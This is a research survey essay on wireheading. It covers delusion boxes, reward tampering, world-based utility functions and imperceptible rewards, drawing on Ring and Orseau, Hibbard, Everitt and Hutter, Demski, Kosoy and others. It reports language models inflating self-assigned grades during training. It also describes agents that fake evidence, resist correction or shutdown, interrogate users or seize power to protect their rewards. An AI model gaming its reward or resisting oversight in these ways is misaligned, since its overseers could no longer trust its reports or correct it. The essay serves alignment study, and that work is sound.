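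Current-function evaluation doesn't solve the problem of the delusion box, just as it didn't stop the observation-only agent in the plant example from choosing the photograph. Ring and Orseau's agents already evaluate outcomes this way when they first encounter the box. The goal-seeker's utility function is a fixed rule about observations, and the box changes the observations without changing the rule. The same is true of the reward-seeker, whose fixed rule is to take the latest reward as its utility. Ring and Orseau note that the Gödel Machine would not prevent this either. The Gödel Machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement by its current standard. Hibbard attributed the problems that Dewey, Ring and Orseau found in reinforcement learners to utility functions defined on observations.

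Dewey also had a proposal for designers who can't write down U. His "value learner" has a set of candidate utility functions and a rule for how strongly each history supports each of them:

EU(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) · [ Σᵤ P(U | h) · U(h) ]

Here h ranges over the complete histories that might follow the action. The inner sum averages the candidates' scores, weighted by how likely each candidate is given the history. The post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates this with a drone delivering a sandwich. The drone doesn't know whether its customer is at home or at work, and it gives equal weight to a utility function for each. It can find out, but doing so lowers its score by, say, 0.05. Under its current mix of the two functions, flying to either place scores 0.5, or 0.45 if it finds out first. Under the function it will have after finding out, flying to the right place scores 0.95. The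 drone therefore has to judge plans by what it will later think its utility function is.

The post argues that this doesn't bring back wireheading in the traditional sense, though it sounds like the mistake that leads an agent to edit its own scoring routine. One reason is that the rule P(U | h) stays fixed. If the drone overwrote its memory with "the customer is at home", it would learn nothing about the customer, and a good rule would give the overwriting no weight. We could also avoid the apparent conflict by giving the drone a single utility function, "the sandwich reaches the customer", and treating the customer's location as a fact it is unsure about. The drone would then have a reason, under its current function, to find out where the customer is. But this function is about the customer's location, not the drone's observations.

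A bad rule for P(U | h) brings the problem back. If the designers treat a text message from the customer's phone as proof of the address, the drone may gain by faking a message that gives the nearer address. Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed a defence for agents that treat rewards as evidence about a utility function rather than as the thing to maximise. It restricts the agent to actions that meet a condition stated in terms of the agent's beliefs, so the designers don't have to list every action that would count as wireheading.

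### The easy problem and the hard problem

Current-function evaluation solves what Demski calls "the easy problem of wireheading", in which the designers already have a utility function that captures what they want. In the hard problem, nobody can write such a function down. For example, an agent meant to satisfy a person may find it easier to manipulate that person into being satisfied with less. Demski doubts that Dewey's uncertainty over utility functions is enough to solve the hard problem, or at least finds it unclear how to set up that uncertainty correctly.

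An agent could tamper with its utility function, the evidence it learns that function from, or the observations the function takes as input. Judging outcomes by its current utility function removes only the incentive to tamper with the function itself. An agent in a delusion box alters its observations, and Demski thinks this problem also has an easy and a hard version. The easy version is solved by making utility depend on the agent's world model, as Hibbard proposed, because the agent will not value observations it knows to be false. The hard version remains because no agent has a perfect model of the real world, so it might end up in something that works like a delusion box without recognising it.

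The easy problem can also turn into the hard one when an agent has the right utility function but can't compute it. Demski imagines an AI that wants whatever an ideal society would decide after long deliberation. The AI can't simulate this society, so it has to reason about what the society would conclude. To understand the world it is deciding about, the imagined society might build a simulation that contains a copy of the AI. If the copy can break out and take over the deliberations, the AI may be able to make its own goals easier to satisfy by choosing as the copy would. The utility function hasn't changed, but the AI's choices now affect what it believes the function to be. Demski suggests that the AI ignore any influence its actions have on its estimate of its own utility function, and plan as if it could affect only the real world.

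Some researchers think that much of this discussion misdescribes reinforcement learning, since a network trained with rewards may not have reward as its goal. Dewey wrote that reinforcement learners maximise expected observed rewards by definition, but that is not true of such a network. Demski accepts the criticism but thinks a problem remains, because rewards can't correct a system that models the process handing them out instead of what the designers meant. If its model is accurate, that system will predict the rewards at least as well as one that models the designers' intentions. A critic replied that a system might acquire good values before it learns anything about its training, and that those values could then persist. Demski disagreed, with low confidence, because he suspects that the order in which large networks learn things makes little difference.

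### Language models that grade themselves

Experiments can test whether training produces this behaviour. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested a simple case in which a model writes an answer, grades it, and receives the grade as its reward.

They first prove a result about POMDPs. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on observations. In every state, some "wireheading" action yields an expected reward of 1, while honest actions never yield more than some r below 1. With discount factor γ, an agent that wireheads forever collects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). An agent that acts honestly once, and as well as possible afterwards, collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, so wireheading is always better. This is close to Ring and Orseau's argument with P set to 1, since the agent is certain that its box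 works.

Africa and Ting trained two fairly small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

The experiment had three conditions. In "Control", the model answered and received its true score as the reward. In "Honest", it also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the true score. In "Selfgrade", the reward was the model's own grade. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from the model's control over its reward, not from the act of grading.

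On summarisation, Llama's reward in Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In Control, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. In Selfgrade, grade inflation was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. In Honest, it was about 0.55 for summaries and around or below zero for the other tasks.

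More than half of the inflation on summaries therefore appears even when inflated grades earn nothing. Some of this is probably overconfidence, as Africa and Ting suggest, but ROUGE may exaggerate it by giving low scores to good summaries that use different words from the reference. Africa and Ting also suggest that models inflate more on ambiguous tasks because a guaranteed high grade is more attractive when the true score is uncertain. The cap on grades is a simpler factor that could also contribute. Because grades can't go above 1, inflation can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy, so a model that is usually right has little room to inflate.

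Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic in Selfgrade while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting read this as a sign that capable models may treat honest work and wireheading as additive sources of reward. But correct answers earned no reward of their own in this condition, so it seems more likely that the model retained an ability it already had. The theory allows accuracy to persist or fall, because an agent that controls its grade has no reason to answer either well or badly. Ring and Orseau's agents could likewise keep watering the plant behind the false picture.

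The experiment supports the theory's prediction about behaviour. When a model's reward depends on something it writes, a few hundred rounds of training can be enough to separate the reward from the quality of the work. The experiment is weaker evidence about motives. Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever came before a high reward, so a model could learn to write high grades without knowing where its rewards come from. The experiment also doesn't test the threshold 1/(2 − r), because the model didn't have to discover the box or weigh the risk that it might not exist. Africa and Ting warn that larger models might resist inflating their grades, or might do it more subtly. They add that a model that understands its situation might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether its developers deploy it.

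### Could we just give the agent what it wants?

If an agent wants only a picture of a green plant, its owner could simply show it one. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues more generally that some of the unintended goals AI systems may acquire would take very little to satisfy. The post's leading candidate is a desire for reward or high scores. Developers who refuse to satisfy such a goal give the system a needless reason to work against them. The post compares the goal to hunger. A good person can be hungry, but hunger can lead almost anyone to steal if they have no honest way to eat.

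In the post's main example, an AI called Alex wouldn't give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1% risk of getting 0. Its developers promise it nearly the full reward after every task unless they catch it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work. Suppose Alex's honest work would score 0.5, successful tampering would get it a reward of 1, and being caught would get it 0. If the reward is just the score, tampering has the higher expected reward unless the chance of detection is at least 50%. If Alex instead gets 0.99 for cooperating, plus a bonus of up to 0.01 that depends on its score, honest work gets it 0.995, so a 0.5% chance of detection is enough to deter tampering.

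Redwood Research gives a similar condition for attempts to take power. If all of an AI's unintended goals take few resources to satisfy, it should cooperate as long as its chance of successfully taking power is below 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep their promise. If it is 90% confident, the threshold is about 89%. Promising to satisfy an AI's goals in return for cooperation can fail if the AI doesn't trust its developers, is very confident of winning, or also has goals that take many resources to satisfy. In the last case, keeping the promise could even do harm. If a desire for reward drives 90% of an AI's behaviour and a desire for power drives the rest, satisfying the desire for reward may leave power as its main motive.

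It is also hard to find out what an AI wants. The post describes offering Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a donation to charity and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In two attempts the model denied having such preferences, although in one of them it chose the donation anyway. The post leaves open how much to trust these answers.

An agent that values only its observations may still be hard to satiate. No outcome in the world matters to it for its own sake, but it can care about outcomes as a means of keeping its observations good. Ring and Orseau reached this conclusion in the second half of their paper, where the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the agent either stays as it is or turns into a "simpleton" that always receives a reward of 0. An optimal reward-seeker with a delusion box gets a reward of 1 at exactly the steps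 when its code is intact, so it behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to survive. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, or make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne have since argued that advanced agents would intervene in how they receive their rewards.

The strength of this motive depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose it receives 1 at every step, but each step carries a 0.1% chance that somebody interferes and ends the rewards for good, and the agent could cut this risk to 0.01% by seizing control of its surroundings. Over 10 steps, this would raise its expected total from 9.945 to 9.995, a gain of about half a percent. Over 10,000 steps, it would raise the total from about 999 to about 6,321. The agent has the same utility at each step in both cases,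 and a false picture is just as easy to provide, so the much larger gain from taking control comes from the longer horizon.

Redwood Research's proposal fits the agent with the short horizon. It assumes that developers can satisfy the AI separately on each task, and it excludes an AI that wants rewards as a source of long-term power. Redwood Research also acknowledges that satiation would stop being safe once AIs became vastly more powerful than humanity. Its follow-up, *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, suggests giving an AI a relatively safe, easily satisfied motive before reinforcement learning begins. If the AI then learns to exploit flaws in its rewards, training might strengthen this motive instead of a more dangerous one. Users could later neutralise the motive by honestly telling the AI that it will get the maximum score whatever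 it does.

A satisfied agent still has little reason to water the plant. The small bonus gives it a reason, but only if the developers can tell whether the plant is alive. If they check through the same camera as the agent, they will give it the bonus even when the camera is pointed at a photograph of a living plant.

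## Does defining utility over an inferred world solve the problem, or only rename it?

An agent that wants a green picture will settle for a photograph, so Hibbard proposed scoring what the agent believes about the world instead of what it sees. He compared this to watching a film, which doesn't change his beliefs about the real world because he knows it is make-believe. But such an agent would still have to form its beliefs from its actions and observations, so its goal might be just a more complicated function of the same data.

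### Hibbard's construction

Hibbard's agent first chooses a model. AIXI considers every program that fits its history, but Hibbard's agent keeps a single program q, which can include chance events. Given a history h, it keeps the program with the largest value of

P(h | q) · ρ(q)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h in response to the actions in h, and ρ(q) is a prior probability that halves with each extra bit of program length. Suppose q produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. It produces the sequence 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A fair coin produces the same sequence with probability 0.125, so after seeing it the agent would consider the coin more probable than q if q were even one bit longer than the coin's program.

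The chosen program has hidden internal states that change as it runs. Let z be one possible history of those states. The designers supply a score u(h, z) for each combination of h and z, and the utility of h is the average score, weighted by how probable each z is given h:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

The agent then chooses actions by the same recursion as Ring and Orseau's agents, with this u(h) as the utility of a history. It can't use u(h) until it has a model, so for its first M steps Hibbard gives it a separate training function that motivates it to learn one. The designers also have to describe what they value before they know what the model will contain, and their description may match nothing in it.

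### Guessing a hidden bit

Hibbard's first example is a world of three hidden bits, s, r and v. At each step:

- s becomes 1 if exactly one of the old r and v was 1, and otherwise becomes 0; but with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value
- r takes the old value of s
- v takes the old value of r

The agent observes s and v but never r. Part of its action is a guess at r, and its utility is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. It also has a simple delusion box, a switch that lets it choose both of its observations.

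The agent first has to discover that r exists. If it leaves the switch off, its observations mostly repeat a cycle of seven pairs. Two bits have only four combinations, too few to record the position in a cycle of seven. If the agent overrides its observations for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes where it would have been without the override, so something outside the observations must store the position. Hibbard wrote a program to search 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. He argues, without a full proof, that an agent with enough training will very probably learn them. Coincidence could still mislead it, for instance if the rare errors in s lined up with one of its own actions.

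Once the agent has the right model, it guesses whichever value of r is more likely, and its utility is the probability of that value. With the switch off, r is easy to guess because it is always the previous value of s. If the agent overrides its observations for one step, it misses a value of s and has to predict it, and the prediction is right 99% of the time. If the override lasts longer, the errors build up. Hibbard's rules imply the following figures.

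| Consecutive steps overridden | Chance that the next guess is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.96 |
| 70 | 0.72 |
| 700 | 0.50 |

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives the accuracy as 0.99 with the switch off and 0.5 with it on. The first figure seems slightly too low, since the agent has already seen the value it needs, but this doesn't affect the argument. Overriding the observations makes the guesses worse and brings no benefit, because the utility function isn't defined over observations, so the agent leaves the switch off. An agent whose utility was 1 whenever it saw a 1 would turn the switch on and leave it on.

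In the second example, the agent has to predict a bit that it can see. The bit keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent can be certain of three predictions in every four and has to guess the other, so its average utility is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it permanently overrides its observations, its average utility falls to 0.5. But this result depends on defining utility in terms of the hidden bit that causes the observation. If the agent had to predict the observation itself, it could choose every observation in advance and get an average utility of 1.

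### When is it worth looking?

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove that agents of this kind never delude themselves. His general explanation is that an agent must keep observing the world to have accurate beliefs about it. He notes that this gives the agent no reason to keep observing a deterministic world once it has learned how that world works. If the error rate in the first example were 0, the agent could override its observations forever and still guess r correctly. Hibbard doesn't consider this a serious problem in practice because he thinks our universe is fundamentally random.

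Randomness may not be enough, though. In both of his examples, the agent's task is to guess correctly, so accurate beliefs are directly useful. For most goals, accurate beliefs are useful only if they can change what the agent does. Suppose the agent has watered its plant and can do nothing else for it. If it looks, it has a 0.8 chance of becoming certain that the plant is alive and a 0.2 chance of becoming certain that it is dead, for an average utility of 0.8. If it covers the lens, it stays 80% confident that the plant is alive, and its utility is again 0.8. Now suppose that a brown plant is dying rather than dead, and that hard pruning saves half of all dying plants but kills healthy ones. The agent does best to look, and to prune only if it sees brown, which raises its expected utility to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

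A world-based agent therefore has no reason to fake its observations for their own sake, but it also has no reason to protect them unless it might act on them. If the agent wanted the camera's electricity for something else, it might well switch the camera off.

Hibbard's result also depends on which part of the world the utility function is about. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter prove a version of the result under an extra assumption, then show that without that assumption a utility function over states can directly favor self-delusion. For example, the light that reaches the camera is part of the environment, so a utility function that is 1 whenever green light reaches the camera is a function of the environment's state. An agent with this utility function would still tape up the photograph.

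### Rewriting the goal as a function of the history

Formally, Hibbard's u(h) is a history-based utility. Hibbard points out that it has to take account of actions, since an agent that ignored its own actions couldn't allow for the fact that some of them would blind it. Any world-based utility U(s) becomes history-based too when the agent averages it over the possible states:

u(h) = Σₛ P(s | h) · U(s)

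Let π be a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action given the history so far. The expected utility of following π is

Σₛ P(s | π) · U(s) = Σₕ P(h | π) · Σₛ P(s | h) · U(s) = Σₕ P(h | π) · u(h)

The first equality is the law of total expectation. In the same way, we can find the average height of the pupils in a school by taking the average for each class and then averaging those figures, giving more weight to larger classes. Each class corresponds to a history. The second equality substitutes the definition of u(h). The two utility functions therefore have the same expected value for every policy, so an agent would make the same choices with either.

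This works because P(s | h) doesn't depend on the policy. The policy affects the world only through the agent's actions, and those are already in h. If h contained only observations, we would also need to know the policy to infer s. For example, a green picture is good evidence of a living plant if the agent waters its plants, but not if it tapes photographs over the lens.

Researchers who work on POMDPs often make this conversion one step at a time. As *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) explains, we can replace the hidden state with the agent's belief, which is a probability distribution b over the possible states. The reward for an action a is then the average reward under that belief:

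r(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) · r(s, a)

The agent always knows its own belief, so treating that belief as the state turns a problem with hidden states into one without them. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) uses the same reduction. The conversion preserves expected values, but it can lose mathematical guarantees about how well an agent will learn.

We can now write the goal of keeping the plant alive as a function of what the agent did and saw.

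| Action | Picture | Probability of the picture | u(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water the plant | Green | 0.8 | 1 |
| Water the plant | Brown | 0.2 | 0 |
| Tape up the photograph | Green | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The expected utilities are 0.8 for watering and 0.3 for the photograph, the same as the world-based figures. An observation-only utility can't reproduce the table, because it would have to give "green" a value of 1 after watering and 0.3 after taping.

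With only these two plans, a designer could still get the right totals by assigning a utility of 0.3 to seeing green and 2.8 to seeing brown. Watering then scores 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 2.8 = 0.8, and the photograph scores 0.3. But the agent would now prefer to see a dead plant. If it could also leave the plant dry and the lens uncovered, it would expect a utility of 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 2.8 = 2.05 from doing so, when the right figure is 0.3.

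No utility function over observations alone can make watering the best of these three plans, because seeing brown would have to be worth more than seeing green for watering to beat the photograph, and the reverse would have to be true for it to beat leaving the plant dry.

### What is left of the distinction

Conversely, if our description of the world includes a complete record of what the agent has done and seen, then every history-based utility is a function of the state of the world. So the suspicion that Hibbard only renamed the problem is partly right. The important distinction is whether a utility function can take account of the agent's actions. Even an observation-only utility would be enough if the agent's observations included a reliable log of its actions, since it could then value a green picture with tape differently from one without.

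The translation also depends on the agent's prior beliefs about hidden states. The value of 0.3 in the table combines the value of a living plant, which is 1, with the agent's belief that an unwatered plant has a 30% chance of surviving. Another agent might value the plant just as much but believe that an unwatered plant has a 95% chance of surviving. It would give "photograph, green" a value of 0.95 and choose the photograph. As long as the tape stayed in place, the agent could not discover its mistake through the camera.

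Two programs can disagree about the world in a way that no observation the agent makes will ever settle. Suppose one describes a world with a plant behind the shed, and the other describes a world without one. They predict the same observations, but the program with the plant is one bit longer. However long the agent watches, it should give the hidden plant a probability of 1/3. An agent that averages over both programs will give the plant some weight in its decisions. Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable program, so it will act as if the plant doesn't exist.

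A goal is also easier to write as U(s) than as u(h). If an agent has two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories after ten steps. To write u(h) by hand, a designer would have to choose a value for each of them. With U(s), the designer can specify that the plant should be alive, and the agent can work out the million values from its world model. If it learns that green paint can fool the camera, it will revise those values without help. This is an advantage of Hibbard's approach, but it makes the agent's behavior depend on the quality of its model. Hibbard gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair.

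### Two ways to tamper with a reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between tampering with a reward function and tampering with its inputs. An agent tampers with the function if it changes the program that calculates its rewards or interferes with the feedback people use to update that program. It tampers with the inputs if it leaves the program alone but feeds it false information. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination.

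Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, which is exploiting loopholes in a reward function. They think wireheading needs its own remedy and propose designing systems so that agents cannot gain control of their reward signals. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process would hold back a sufficiently capable agent indefinitely. They look instead for designs that give the agent no reason to tamper with it.

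The method uses diagrams in which arrows represent causal influence. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward. A diagram can therefore rule out this motive, but it can't show on its own that the agent has it.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with the reward function using a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The agent's designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that change how much rocks and diamonds are worth. They work out what an optimal agent of each kind would do.

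| Kind of agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximises the rewards it will receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both worth 1, then collects both |
| Judges by its current function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Judges by its current function and ignores later changes to it | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and collects diamonds |
| Treats the intended function as unknown and the user's feedback as evidence | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

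The rock-collecting agent shows a drawback of current-function evaluation. If an agent correctly predicts that its later self will act on a different function, it has a reason to prevent the change, even when the change is a correction. If the agent instead ignores later changes, it plans as if it will always have its current function. That assumption is false, but it removes the reason to resist correction. Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing between these designs based on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

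These results depend on assumptions that may fail in practice. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines can read the function, the agent may want to change the function to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Another is that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on what the reward function will later be. For the agent that plans for later changes, the function must also carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, the agent might change it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

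An agent that treats the user's feedback as evidence has no reason to falsify it, if similar assumptions hold. But it does have a reason to get more information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user. Its designers also have to tell it how feedback relates to what the user wants, because it never observes the intended reward and so can't learn this from experience.

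Another proposal avoids that difficulty by having the agent estimate what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent then maximises that function, which it can't change by manipulating the user now. But it may ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

### Histories and beliefs as inputs

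To illustrate input tampering, Everitt and colleagues let the agent cover parts of its view with fake diamonds, which they compare to small pictures taped to a camera lens. The reward function counts the diamonds observed in the goal area, so the agent can get the largest reward by covering its whole view with fakes and then going there.

An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has some reason to keep the picture accurate, because it needs to see where it is going. If the reward function had a separate camera, the agent could cover that camera and still see.

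In principle, a reward function that takes the whole history as input can prevent this. If some fixed sequence of actions reliably completes the task, the function can give rewards only while the agent follows that sequence. In the example, the agent would have to take one step up, go to the right and stop. This shows that a suitable function exists, but Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it would usually be easier to program the actions directly. A useful function would have to recognise success and let the agent work out how to achieve it.

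Hibbard proposed a reward function that evaluates the agent's beliefs. A belief can't contain more information than the history it came from, so a history-based function can do anything a belief-based one can. Beliefs are more convenient because they summarise a long history and contain everything the agent uses to plan. But the reward function has to interpret them correctly. Suppose an agent meant to keep a plant alive records 90% confidence that the plant is alive as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and after further training it records the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function still reads the first number as the plant's chance of being alive, it will now encourage the agent to let the plant die.

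### When an agent can change its own beliefs

The photograph changes what the agent sees but not what it believes. Suppose the agent can also edit its memory. It tapes up the photograph, leaves the plant dry, and alters its records to show that it watered the plant and never touched the lens. When it later sees green, it will be certain that the plant is alive, even though the plant's chance of surviving is still 0.3.

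Whether the agent will do this depends on how it evaluates the plan. If it uses its present model to predict what will happen to the plant, the plan scores 0.3 and watering scores higher. If it predicts what it will later believe and scores that belief, the plan scores 1.0. An agent with a world-based utility function can therefore still deceive itself if it judges its plans by beliefs that those plans would corrupt.

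Translating U(s) into u(h) doesn't prevent this, because the translation assumes that h is what the agent really did and saw, and a physical memory can be wrong. An agent that updates its beliefs correctly should expect its later confidence to equal its present confidence on average, as the agent did before it looked at the watered plant. But an agent that plans to edit its memory now gives the plant a 30% chance of being alive and expects to be certain later that it is alive. This mismatch is a sign that the plan would corrupt the agent's beliefs.

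In his 2015 book, Hibbard makes explicit which model the agent uses to evaluate possible histories. His two-argument utility function takes the history up to the present, from which the agent infers its model, and a longer possible history, which the agent evaluates using that model. The agent therefore gains nothing from a plan that would lead it to adopt a more favorable model later.

The drawback of defining utility over an inferred world is that the agent may resist learning. Suppose its present model classifies a plastic plant as alive. If it predicts that a better model would lead it to throw the plant away, its present utility function counts this as a loss, so it has a reason to prevent the update. Hibbard describes this as an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and the agent's definition, since its designers included the updates in that definition. An agent that was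 unsure which of several models was right could instead treat the update as learning a fact about the plant.

Everitt and colleagues similarly conclude that an agent that plans for changes in its beliefs may try to preserve its current model, or ensure that any change to the model comes with a matching change to its reward function. An agent that ignores such changes has no reason to influence its later models, as long as its reward function is fixed and its model affects the world only through its actions.

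Even then, the agent's beliefs have to contain the information that the reward function needs. A model trained only to predict observations need not represent the plant behind the shed unless some possible observation would reveal the plant's condition. If the agent can look, designers can reward it only once its beliefs make clear that the plant is alive, which gives it a reason to walk round the shed. If nothing the agent can do would reveal the plant's condition, this method won't help.

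## When can an agent learn the value of what it does not see?

An agent that cares about hidden states may never find out how well it is doing. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) worked out when such an agent can still learn to do well. An imperceptible reward depends on the state of the environment and doesn't appear in the agent's observations when it accrues. Her example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save somebody in Africa. If the donation saves a life, Alice won't see it happen and may never hear of it.

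### A hidden coin

In a simple version of Kosoy's first example, somebody tosses a fair coin before the agent starts and never shows the agent the result. At every step the agent calls heads or tails. It earns a reward of 1 if its call matches the coin and 0 if not, but its observation is blank either way. No mistake does lasting damage, and the agent knows everything about the problem except how the coin fell. Since no observation bears on the coin, the agent's probability of heads stays at 1/2, and every policy has an expected reward of 1/2 per step.

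Regret measures what this ignorance costs. It is the expected utility of a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start, minus the expected utility of the actual agent. Bayesian regret averages the difference over the environments the agent considers possible:

Regret(π) = Σₑ P(e) · [V*(e) − V(π, e)]

Here P(e) is the prior probability of environment e, V*(e) is the best expected utility that any policy could get there, and V(π, e) is the expected utility that policy π gets there. The reference agent always calls the coin correctly and gets utility 1 per step, so the regret is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 per step. If the agent were learning, its regret per step would fall towards 0 over time, but here it stays at 1/2.

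We can translate U(s) into u(h) by replacing the hidden reward with its expected value given the history. Heads and tails are equally likely given any history, so either call now has a reward of 1/2. Each policy has the same expected utility as before, but the reference agent now also gets only 1/2 per step, because the new reward function rewards correct and wrong calls equally. The regret is therefore 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, so by this measure the agent has nothing left to learn, even though it still doesn't know how the coin fell.

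Suppose the agent can spend a step looking at the coin, earning nothing on that step. Over 100 steps, it can look once and then call correctly 99 times. The reference agent doesn't need to look and earns 100, so the regret is 1, or 0.01 per step. After the translation, the reference agent also earns 99, because a correct call has an expected reward of 1 only if the history includes a look. The regret is again 0, so the translated problems have the same regret even though the agent can learn the answer in only one of them.

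Kosoy also gives a practical reason to keep track of the hidden reward. The translated reward function is more complicated than the original, so a general-purpose learning algorithm that ignores the original may need far more computation.

### States defined by what they would lead an agent to observe

The coin is a problem because its two states have different rewards but no observable difference. Kosoy compares this to Alice caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world behaves the same whether or not the monster exists. Her remedy is to attach rewards to "instrumental states". An instrumental state specifies, for every policy, the probability of everything the agent would observe. If two hidden states give the same probabilities under every policy, they are the same instrumental state and have the same reward. Heads and tails are one instrumental state, so no reward defined this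 way can distinguish them.

An invented example shows what else this requires. A box has two levers, A and B. The agent can pull one of them, once, and a bell then rings or stays silent. The instrumental state of the box is a pair (p, q), where p is the chance that lever A would ring the bell and q is the chance that lever B would. The possible pairs fill a square whose corners are the boxes in which neither lever works, both work, only A works, or only B works.

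Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets the "neither" box or the "both" box. Whichever lever it pulls, the bell rings with probability 1/2. The same is true if the toss decides between "only A" and "only B". No experiment open to the agent can tell these two lotteries apart, so they must have the same expected reward:

R(neither) + R(both) = R(only A) + R(only B)

The reward R = p/2 + q/2 obeys this rule, but a reward of 1 for a box in which both levers work and 0 for any other box breaks it. Kosoy's general requirement is that rewards be affine, meaning that the reward of a mixture of states is the average of the states' rewards, weighted by their shares in the mixture.

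She also requires rewards to be continuous, so that differences in what the agent would observe far in the future can change the reward only slightly. This rules out a reward that is 1 if a bell never rings and 0 if it eventually does. Demski's button has the same structure, but his argument was about what a program can compute, whereas this limit comes from what an experiment can find out.

Theorem 1 in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* shows that for any continuous, affine reward, there is an experiment that is certain to end and that gives an unbiased (correct on average) estimate of the reward of the state in which it began. A single run can still be well off. Conversely, any experiment that is certain to end and has bounded scores defines a continuous, affine reward. To estimate R = p/2 + q/2, for example, the agent can toss a fair coin to choose a lever, pull it, and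 score 1 if the bell rings and 0 if it doesn't, which gives an expected score of exactly R.

An experiment may ruin what it measures. Kosoy imagines Clippy, an agent that wants paperclips, in front of a closed box. Levers on the outside control manipulators that can shape the scrap metal inside, while a few mice run around and disrupt the work. The sounds from the box give Clippy some idea of what is happening. Clippy can also open a shutter and look through a window, but opening the shutter makes the manipulators move chaotically and spoil whatever they have made. Clippy should therefore look now and then to learn which lever movements work, and otherwise keep the shutter closed and make paperclips that it can't see. An agent that valued only the sight of paperclips would have to open the shutter to gain anything, even though this would spoil them.

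Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on both the agent's history and the instrumental state. The agent can estimate these rewards only while it remembers the history. This class of rewards is also too broad to distinguish intelligent behaviour, because every policy, however foolish, is optimal for some reward in the class. For example, a reward of 1 for each step on which the agent has so far followed a given policy makes that policy optimal.

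### What the regret bound assumes and guarantees

Kosoy proves her regret bound for a setting with finitely many states and actions in which the agent always sees what state it is in. The reward can still be imperceptible, because the states are visible labels and the agent has to discover what they mean. In her example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls into bins by weight. It sees which balls are gold, but it doesn't know whether gold is heavier than silver until it does an experiment.

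The bound assumes a fixed limit on the average length of the experiment. It also assumes that there are no traps, meaning mistakes that permanently reduce what the agent can achieve, so it excludes cases where the agent can be destroyed.

The algorithm draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for an episode, runs the experiment, and then draws again. If the experiment takes 10 steps and an episode lasts 90, the agent spends a tenth of its time on experiments. With 990-step episodes, it would spend only a hundredth, but it would also learn about its reward less often. Kosoy shows that a suitable compromise makes the average regret per step approach 0 as the discount factor approaches 1, that is, as the agent gives more and more weight to the distant future.

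This guarantee holds in the limit. Kosoy leaves a smaller term out of the statement but warns that it could matter in practice, because it grows with the variety of ways the environment might work, and that variety may be huge in a realistic model. She left for later work the case in which the agent can't see its state.

### Values that no experiment could inform

An agent can act sensibly on its prior beliefs about something it will never check. Suppose it knows that the hidden coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. It should call heads every time, for an expected reward of 0.6 per step. Its expected regret will be 0.4 per step forever, but calling tails would be worse. However, the agent has no assurance that experience will correct its beliefs if they are wrong. Kosoy's restriction is therefore a condition for learning, and it gives no reason to call the excluded preferences irrational.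 She accepts that an agent could have entirely unobservable rewards if its designers gave up on guarantees of learning.

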